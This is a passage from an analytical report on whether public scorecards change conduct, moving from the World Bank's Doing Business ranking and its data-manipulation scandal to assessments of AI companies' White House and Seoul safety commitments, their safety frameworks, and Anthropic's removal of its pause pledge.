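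Over 50 countries also had committees that used the ranking to plan reforms. These countries averaged 2.7 counted reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They rose 11 places between 2007 and 2014, while the rest fell 13. But Doshi and colleagues did not know when each committee began. Some countries may have started reforming before they set up a committee, and a government that wants to cut red tape is likely to do both.

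A better test is whether reform sped up after the Bank began ranking countries in 2006. The Bank had published the underlying data since 2002, so Doshi and colleagues looked for a break in 2006 in four measures of how hard it is to start a business. All four improved more after that date. Once they allowed for the existing downward trend, only two showed a break: the number of procedures fell by about 2 percent and the cost by about 5 percent in the first year. Both results were significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. The ranking probably helped, but the measured effect is far smaller than politicians implied in their speeches.

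Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. Each read the same four economic facts about an unnamed country and rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to recommend investing there. One group was also told that the country ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. Ratings were about 1.1 points lower in the group told 130th than in the group told 30th.

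Nearly all of this difference came from the bad rank. Investors who saw a rank of 130th scored the country about one point lower than those who saw no rank, while a rank of 30th made no significant difference. After adjustment for the investors' backgrounds, the penalty for the bad rank falls to 0.6 points and is significant only at the 10 percent level, according to a table by Doshi and colleagues, although they describe it as significant at the 1 percent level in all four of their tests. Real investors know far more than five facts about a country, so the effect on actual investment is probably smaller.

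### How countries climbed, and why the Bank closed the ranking

India is the best-documented case of a government that set out to raise its rank for ease of doing business. Narendra Modi campaigned on the country's poor rank before becoming prime minister in 2014, then set a target of 50th, and later 30th. His government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also gave the states a 98-point reform plan and ranked them on it. India rose 30 places to 100th in a single edition. Opposition leader Rahul Gandhi replied that ministers should ask Indians, not outsiders, whether business had become easier.

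The World Bank's Doing Business rankings mostly scored written rules, so a government could gain places by rewriting a regulation that officials had never applied. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison with the Bank's own surveys of firms, in which the rankings were largely unrelated to business practice. Some firms in countries ranked low for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries ranked higher.

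Countries with reform committees rose about 1.03 places in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking per reform, nearly twice as many as countries without them. Doshi and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test. The committees may simply have been competent, but they evidently chose reforms that counted toward the ranking. Indian officials also lobbied the Bank's scoring team directly. None of this was cheating, and some of the reforms were surely useful, but a rising rank became weaker evidence that a country was a better place to do business.

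The Bank's own handling of the scores did more damage. In January 2018 its chief economist, Paul Romer, said that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to hurt Chile's socialist government, then withdrew the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, thought a plot unlikely but argued that the numbers still weren't credible. The Bank had changed its method often, and each change could alter a country's rank even if the country itself had changed nothing.

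In August 2020 the World Bank paused its *Doing Business* report because of irregularities in the data, and in September 2021 it ended the report. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, found that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior officials, raising its rank from 85th to 78th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China's, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, disputed the findings about her role. WilmerHale also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's and Azerbaijan's data in the 2020 edition.

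The ranking was worth manipulating because governments cared so much about it. The Bank was badly placed to resist their pressure, since the countries it ranked were its owners and customers, and its staff advised some of them on how to improve their rank. The UBC team had no such ties to most of the countries it scored, but it lacked the Bank's influence. An AI scorecard that significantly affected companies' sales or share prices would attract similar pressure, especially if the companies helped to pay for it.

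### Who puts the pressure on

A published score can work through a government's or company's wish to look good, through investors and buyers, through domestic politics, or through the careers of the officials responsible. The evidence for these routes varies a lot.

Some governments and companies clearly want to rank well, though it is hard to measure how much. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia declared in 2006 that he wanted a top-ten place in *Doing Business*. Danone (2021) issued a press release when it topped ATNI's ranking, and restated its goal of full compliance with the formula code by 2030. The prestige of a high rank depends on who else is paying attention, and Norway's fisheries ministry seems to have made little of its first place in the UBC audit.

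Money mattered more in some of these reviews than in others. The investors in the experiment reacted to a bad rank, and FTSE4Good could remove a company from an index that ethical funds follow. But in the trafficking study, the amount of US aid a country received made little difference, and countries that passed a law got no extra aid afterwards. No one seems to have shown that parents use ATNI's scores to choose formula.

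Domestic politics was important in India, where both sides used the ranking against each other. Domestic pressure can also come from the press. After Honduras received a middling trafficking grade in 2004, the newspaper *El Heraldo* urged the government to do better, partly because it might lose American cooperation. Kelley and Simmons found that news coverage of trafficking in a country increased after the country was included in the report. Domestic pressure requires voters or journalists who can embarrass a government, so it is probably weaker under repressive governments. In their data, countries with fewer civil liberties were less likely to pass an anti-trafficking law.

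Officials' career concerns may matter most when a score can be attributed to one office. When Pakistan was removed from the trafficking watch list, its Interior Ministry celebrated and credited its minister by name. A ministry can hardly do that with a score for 44 aspects of fisheries management, because several agencies and the fishing industry share responsibility for them.

### Conditions that recur

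The cases differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate one decisive feature, but a few conditions keep appearing where behaviour changed.

| Scored review | Repeated | A step that would raise the score | Documented change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trafficking grades | Every year | Pass a criminal law | More criminal laws |
| *Doing Business* | Almost every year until 2020 | Remove a procedure or fee | Modest cuts in formal red tape |
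| KLD ratings | Every year | Reduce pollution | Lower emissions at poorly rated firms |
| ATNI formula scores | Every two to three years | Extend a policy to all markets | Broader policies at some firms |
| UBC fisheries audit | No | Improve on many of 44 questions | None |

Repeating a scored review gives the scored party a reason to act, because it can improve its next grade. It helps even more if the party can take a specific step on its own authority before the next review. A parliament can pass a trafficking law in one session, and a company can rewrite a policy in a few months. The EU's fishing cards had both features, neither of which the UBC scores had. But Feihe and Yili show that repetition alone isn't enough if nobody who matters to a company cares about its grade.

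The list of cases is biased toward success. Scholars study famous rankings, and hundreds of others have ended without anyone checking whether they changed anything. The conditions in the table are therefore reasonable guesses about what helps, and a scorecard could meet all of them and still fail.

Most of the documented changes are also changes to formal rules. Governments passed laws and cut formal procedures, and formula makers revised policies while their conduct scores stayed low. This may be because rules are easier to change than behaviour, or easier for researchers to count. The exception is toxic emissions, where the researchers had data that the other reviewers lacked. Since the late 1980s, US law has required industrial plants to report their releases of listed chemicals to a public register. The plants estimate many of the figures themselves, but they all report on the same form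 every year. Chatterji and Toffel could therefore check what companies did without relying on KLD's ratings. AI companies publish nothing nearly as uniform about their safety work.

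## Sixteen AI companies scored on their 2023 White House commitments

Even without uniform reports, outsiders can score AI companies on what the companies choose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 16 companies that signed a voluntary code drawn up with the Biden White House. The scores, which measure disclosure at least as much as conduct, ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI, with an average of 53 percent.

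### Eight promises and no test

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. The table lists each commitment, the number of scoring questions Wang and colleagues drew from it, and the 16 companies' average score.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using both staff and outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Work toward sharing information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
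| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish models' capabilities, limitations and proper uses | 7 | 64% |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

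Seven companies signed in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Nobody defined what would count as keeping a commitment. The text doesn't specify, for example, how much testing is enough or who decides. On the day of the first announcement, Fortune (2023) reported that some commitments called for outside oversight but didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

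The promises are also narrow. Those that mention particular models cover only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model released by July 2023. A company that never built such a model could argue that much of the text did not apply to it. For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. Some of the wording is also weak, such as "work toward" sharing information and "commit generally" to protecting children.

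### Turning "protecting children" into a yes or no

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 questions, each based on a passage from the text, and wrote criteria for answering yes. In the seventh commitment, one of the vaguest, companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content), advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Each of these promises became one question.

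To pass the question on trust and safety, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that it had resources or authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the scorers did not accept it as a trust and safety team. A company could pass the question on children by working with organisations that fight child sexual abuse material. Meta passed, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted those steps.

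The commitment's title also mentions research on avoiding harmful bias, but the conversion left bias out of all four questions. Adobe had published research on fairness in AI but got no credit for it, because the scorers did not count fairness research as safety research. With a question on bias, Adobe would probably have scored about two points higher.

The evidence was the companies' own public documents up to 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks. Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool to find more of these documents, then read the results themselves. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

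Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 questions for all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 76 percent is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Publishing the figure still improved on the UBC audit, in which no second person scored the countries from scratch.

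A company's total is the share of the 30 points it earned, so commitments with more points count more. The commitment on public reporting counts three and a half times as much as the one on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. If every commitment counted equally, Microsoft would overtake Google for third place.

### Who scored well

| Signed | Scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
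| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged 41. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted forum membership as evidence on two questions about sharing information. Those questions are worth only about 7 points, though, and the gap is 34. The rest probably arises because the largest developers have the most safety staff and publish the longest technical reports.

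Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off for evidence, while the July 2023 group had 17. But the September group had 15 months and averaged only about 45 percent, compared with 69 percent for the July group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July group's business better. That seems right for a September signer like Scale AI, which mainly prepares training data and tests models for others. The scorers assessed it on Donovan, its product for military and intelligence planning. They found no account of Scale AI's staff testing Donovan for dangers, and gave no credit for the tests the company runs on other companies' models.

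The average score of 92 percent for labelling AI-generated content is misleading, because companies whose main models make no audio or images got all four points by default. Apple's models make images, and it got none of the four points. If Apple had offered no such models, its overall score would have doubled to 27 percent. The eight companies with audio or image models averaged 84 percent, which was still the best result on any commitment.

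Some points were much harder to earn than others. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. None got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues refused OpenAI the point because the fund's description covered what AI can do but not its nature, limitations and impact.

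The scorers may not have applied every criterion evenly. To earn the point for the range of dangers tested, a company had to cover every area in the commitment, including tool use and self-replication (a model making copies of itself). Amazon didn't get the point because the scorers found no evidence of tests in those two areas. Anthropic did, although the scorers' explanation mentions neither area. Anthropic may have published the evidence elsewhere, but readers can't tell from the explanation.

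### Silence and inaction get the same mark

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on a question if they found no adequate public evidence from it. This rule covered nearly all of the scoring, apart from points given by default. The UBC team treated missing information this harshly on only one of its 44 questions, the one about illegal fishing vessels.

The rule gives companies a reason to publish and spares the scorers from guessing. But a zero can mean either that a company does nothing or that it discloses nothing, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. Wang and colleagues concede this and name public reporting as the only exception, but the companies also promised, under the first commitment, to disclose their testing and safety procedures. The rule is therefore fair for the ten questions on testing and public reporting, because a company that discloses nothing on those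 subjects has at least partly broken its promise.

It is much less fair for the security of model weights. The three questions on this are whether a company stores its weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two, Google and Amazon each passed one, and the other 11 companies passed none. A company may have good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Meta and Stability AI also publish the weights of their main models, so they have little to protect after release, though the commitment still covers the weights until then.

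The average score for this commitment depends on how Palantir is scored. In the full version of the study, a table gives Palantir all three points by default because it does not develop frontier models, but the text lists it among the 11 companies with zero. The average is 17 percent if Palantir gets zero and 23 percent if it gets all three points. Both figures appear in the published paper.

Wang and colleagues defend scoring companies on public evidence. They argue that the commitments were prominent public promises from companies that say they support transparency, and that each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They also point out that at least one company passed each question on model weights, so others could probably disclose more without harming their security. This last argument is the most persuasive. Anthropic, for example, has said publicly that it has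 an insider risk programme, and knowing this is unlikely to help anyone much in stealing its weights.

These arguments justify giving a silent company a low mark for disclosure, but not treating that mark as a measure of its security. The abstract conflates the two when it describes "systemically poor performance" on the commitment to protect model weights. The study found that 11 companies had published too little for anyone to judge. Recording "no public evidence" for those companies would have kept the pressure to disclose without implying that they had done nothing.

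A yes has a similar weakness, because it usually relies on the company's own statements. Only evidence from inside the companies could confirm or refute many of these answers.

### What the companies said when asked

Several reporters and researchers questioned the companies directly, and the replies help to distinguish what the companies had not done from what they had done but not disclosed. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done to meet each numbered commitment.

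Amazon replied in January 2025. Schrantz (2025), writing for the company, described working with other companies on ways to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for models' ability to deceive. Wang and colleagues had given Amazon no point for testing with outside experts and recorded "no relevant evidence found", yet under another question they noted that Amazon reported using external testers. So there was some evidence, though it may not have been detailed enough to earn the point. The method they describe doesn't include letting companies correct a draft, a step that might well have caught the discrepancy.

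Asking companies about model weights produced very little information. Amazon described how customers could encrypt their own data but did not mention its weights. Google, in the same set of emails as Schrantz's, said that it developed and stored its models on its own infrastructure, under a general security framework supported by central security teams. This answer would probably not have earned another point, because Wang and colleagues did not accept general security practices as evidence about weights. Both companies may protect their weights well. But if companies give only general answers to direct questions, a reviewer who can only send questions will not learn much more than one who reads their websites.

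The Brennan Center's request covered both the White House commitments and a separate pledge on AI in elections. When the Center rated companies on the elections pledge in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it accepted their written claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information, so those ratings are closer to graded self-reports than to an independent check.

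MIT Technology Review had made a broader check in July 2024, a year after the first signing. It contacted the original seven companies and heard from all but Inflection. Wang and colleagues say its article found more progress on testing, watermarks and safety research than on sharing information, public reporting and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Their own scores broadly match the article, though public reporting did better in the scores.

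Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same period, was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, he said that OpenAI's programme of rewards for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models, and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on this commitment. OpenAI may have widened its programme in the months between the two reviews, or the reviews may have judged the same rules differently.

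Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o into a week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues could not have counted this against OpenAI, because they excluded leaks and press reports. Their method can detect when a company fails to describe its testing, but it would miss a company that described careful testing and then cut it short.

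The companies often judged themselves generously in their own progress reports. Meta claimed credit for sharing information because it had published documents about its models, and Salesforce cited a reward programme that did not clearly cover its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims. They praised Anthropic for a web page listing the actions it has taken on each commitment, but noted that the page did not show that Anthropic had met its commitments.

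### After the White House changed hands

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments survived because nobody formally undid them. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. That wording could cover any government's regulations, so a company could argue that European law would release it.

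For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 companies before the handover whether they would keep their promises. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI and Amazon gave general statements about working with the government, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The three clearest assurances came from companies that scored 50 percent or less, and none of the top four gave one, so a company's willingness to reaffirm its pledge was evidently a poor guide to how much it had documented.

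The Trump administration could have asked for progress reports, but experts who spoke to FedScoop expected it to put less pressure on companies to publish them. They also thought companies would continue much of the work anyway, because they had their own reasons to address the issues involved. If so, the White House may have had little to do with a high score in 2024. Wang and colleagues had no baseline from before July 2023 and did not try to measure what the commitments had changed. They suggested that signatories of future pledges report after six months on what they had done, partly to show outsiders whether their conduct had changed.

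Their evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office, so the scores cannot show whether companies kept their promises after the administration that requested them left office. They published their search scripts and sources, so someone else could fairly easily score the same companies again.

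## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks companies write for themselves

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to test their models, but they did not promise to hold back a model that did badly. Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each promised to set its own risk limit in advance, to publish its approach in a safety framework, and not to build or release a model whose risks it couldn't keep below that limit.

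### What the companies promised in Seoul

Nine of the sixteen had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. The deadline for all sixteen to publish a framework was the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

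The text has eight clauses, reproduced in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Under the first four, a company assesses its models' risks, including before release, and sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced. It also explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. The strongest promise, in clause IV, is that "in the extreme" a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The later clauses cover resources, internal responsibilities and transparency, with an exception for sensitive commercial information.

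Parts of this text are specific enough for a reviewer to use. Companies should set their thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, such as their home governments, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. The text also requires that it "be possible to assess" whether a model has breached the thresholds, so outsiders should be able to use them.

Other parts are much looser. Under clause IV, the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. Another sentence allows approaches to "evolve" if companies explain the changes publicly. This could mean only that a company may improve its methods, or it could mean that a company may change its approach to anything in the eight clauses, including the promise not to deploy, as long as it gives reasons.

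### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already met the easiest commitment, to publish a framework, before the summit. Several other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the last days before the Paris deadline.

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, graded the original sixteen companies soon after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework, and xAI, which had published only a draft and did not release a final version until August.

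The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, was updated on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, to add more signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker run by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, covers twenty companies. At the end of 2025, these companies stood as follows.

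| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The count has probably changed little since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. It also recommended that Mistral publish a full one. By then, both companies were almost sixteen months late.

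In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral argued that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. Mistral had promised to publish one, and the Seoul text makes no exception for open models. Meta, which also released its models' weights, did publish a framework.

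### Scoring what the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework that leaves out most of the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks and found that all of them included safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Only nine contained capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none, although the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk.

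In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management. They drew 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

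Each framework gets between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion. A detailed, firm commitment scores well, "we may consider" scores less, and a framework that doesn't address the criterion scores zero. One researcher drafted the scores for the first three groups and another drafted those for governance, then two colleagues reviewed them all. As in the UBC audit, no two people seem to have scored the same material independently, but readers can check the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

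The table sets the overall scores beside METR's findings on whether each company had stated conditions for halting a model's release or its development.

| Company | SaferAI score | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
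| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

The six companies with both kinds of condition also have the highest scores, though Microsoft ties with Amazon. Halting is only one of SaferAI's many criteria, so this suggests that companies that wrote down when they would stop were also more thorough on the others.

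A "yes" in the table may still mean little. On the criterion for halting, no company scored more than 50 percent. OpenAI got 50 percent for saying that it would "halt further development" at its most dangerous capability level. xAI got the same mark for saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The equal marks are hard to defend, because OpenAI's promise is much stronger.

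The totals are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues deliberately compared a young industry with ones that have managed deadly risks for decades, and they call their criteria aspirational. They estimate that a company that copied its rivals' best passage on every criterion would score 51 percent. The true figure is probably higher. They put the maximum for risk analysis at 28 percent, which is OpenAI's own score. But on one criterion in that group, how well a framework specifies the security that dangerous models need, G42 scored 90 percent and OpenAI 10, so OpenAI could exceed 28 percent by copying G42's passage.

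The scores are most damaging where the criteria overlap with the Seoul text. Under that text, outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has breached a threshold, yet all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and eight scored 10 percent or less on numerical thresholds. Companies should also choose their thresholds with outside input and explain how they chose them. None documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept, and nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance for that decision.

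SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42's lead on matters such as external audits seems to come from specific, public promises. A more general limitation is that SaferAI scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, which in the UBC team's terms means it scored intentions but not implementation. AI Lab Watch, a website that also counts safety research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind.

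### Was the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report late?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It called the release experimental, but within days it opened the model to free users of its Gemini app. It published a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card was six pages long, and critics complained that it contained very little about dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller version at the end of April. It did not declare the model generally available until 17 June.

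That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public could use it, to publish safety results on a fixed timetable, and to disclose which outsiders had tested its models and when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In April it had said that it had not yet published the model card because the release was experimental, and that it had already tested the model for safety.

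The Seoul text doesn't fully support the critics. Clause I requires a company to assess risks before deployment, but not to write up the results by then. In Clause VII, the companies promise "public transparency" about this work, and elsewhere they reaffirm that they will report their models' capabilities and limitations. Neither passage mentions a model card or a date. Clause VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so the letter's request for names and testing dates also went beyond the text.

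Google therefore has the better case on the wording of the promise, but the parliamentarians have the better case on its purpose, because a safety report is most useful to people who are deciding whether and how to use a model. Google later disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, the kind of finding outsiders would want on the first day. If an experimental release doesn't count as deployment, a company can release a model to millions of people and postpone its report for as long as it calls the model experimental.

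A reviewer could avoid the argument by scoring the length of the delay, since neither side disputes the dates. The short card came about three weeks after the public got access, and the fuller one about five weeks after. The promise set no deadline, so the dates alone don't show whether a five-week delay broke it.

### A standard that the company can rewrite

In 2008, the UBC team scored countries against a single fixed text, the Code that governments had adopted in 1995 and that no country could amend alone. The AI companies share the Seoul text, but each fills in the most important terms for itself.

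Companies differ even on what counts as a catastrophe, and a company that sets a stricter threshold is easier to catch breaking it. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI set its threshold for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would be well over xAI's threshold but below OpenAI's.

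A company can also change its thresholds after publishing them. The draft that xAI published in February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI could reasonably reply that a draft isn't binding, but it was the only version outsiders could hold the company to when Grok 4 came out. The final version also replaced "would" with "may" in several places. The draft promised to notify law enforcement immediately, while the final version says only that xAI "may notify" them.

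Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, one threshold covered models that substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 compares the speed with "historical rates" and gives no number. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". But version 3.0 also expanded the framework to cover more dangers, including manipulation of users.

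Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's weaker passages. They caution that a company's internal practice may have stayed the same or even improved while its public text got vaguer. But the Seoul text lets companies change their approaches only if they publish their reasons, so weakening a passage without explanation is easier to criticise as a breach than deciding to revise it.

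This makes it risky to score companies only on whether they keep their own frameworks. The easiest way to get a perfect score would be to promise almost nothing, and Cohere would have far less to comply with than Anthropic. California law allows fines for companies that violate their own frameworks, which gives them another reason to write cautiously. Scoring only the content of the frameworks would reward promises that a company may not keep. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card.

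### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind. The original version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

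Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of the second set, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to follow some of them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

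Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers of such models do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The company also said government action on AI safety had been slow, and a single company might be unable to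 meet the highest security requirements without help from national security agencies.

The admission about thresholds matters for the whole Seoul scheme. An outsider with only public documents has little chance of telling whether a company's models have crossed a capability threshold if the company that had worked with such thresholds the longest could not tell for its own. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases, and it did so for some models in May 2025. The old policy therefore affected its conduct before the company changed it.

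Critics mostly worried about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic had abandoned commitments, including a promise not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asked how far the company had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence posted on the day of the change, argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

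That defence is accurate about the text. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, included a clause under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. But Anthropic had also described the policy as "a first-of-its-kind public commitment", and few readers would have expected such a commitment to lapse if competitors ignored it. Although no clause forbade the change, the critics are right that it made Anthropic's other promises less credible.

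It is less clear whether the new policy satisfies the Seoul text. Clause IV makes no exception for competition, so a company that will not commit to stopping unilaterally has retreated from what it promised there. Anthropic's best defense is the sentence that lets approaches evolve, and it did publish its reasons at length. But that defense works only if the sentence is read broadly enough to let companies revise the promise not to deploy, and clause IV would then not bind any company for long.

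Version 3.0 also introduced a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including any gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances, though the models Anthropic had in February 2026 did not yet require this. Outsiders can learn more from regular reports than from a promise to pause that may never take effect, but disclosing a risk in a report does not oblige the company to stop.

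### Other companies' pause pledges

By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks generally. As Axios pointed out, several of those reviewers are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI, so their disapproval was predictable. But some of the changes can be checked in the companies' own texts.

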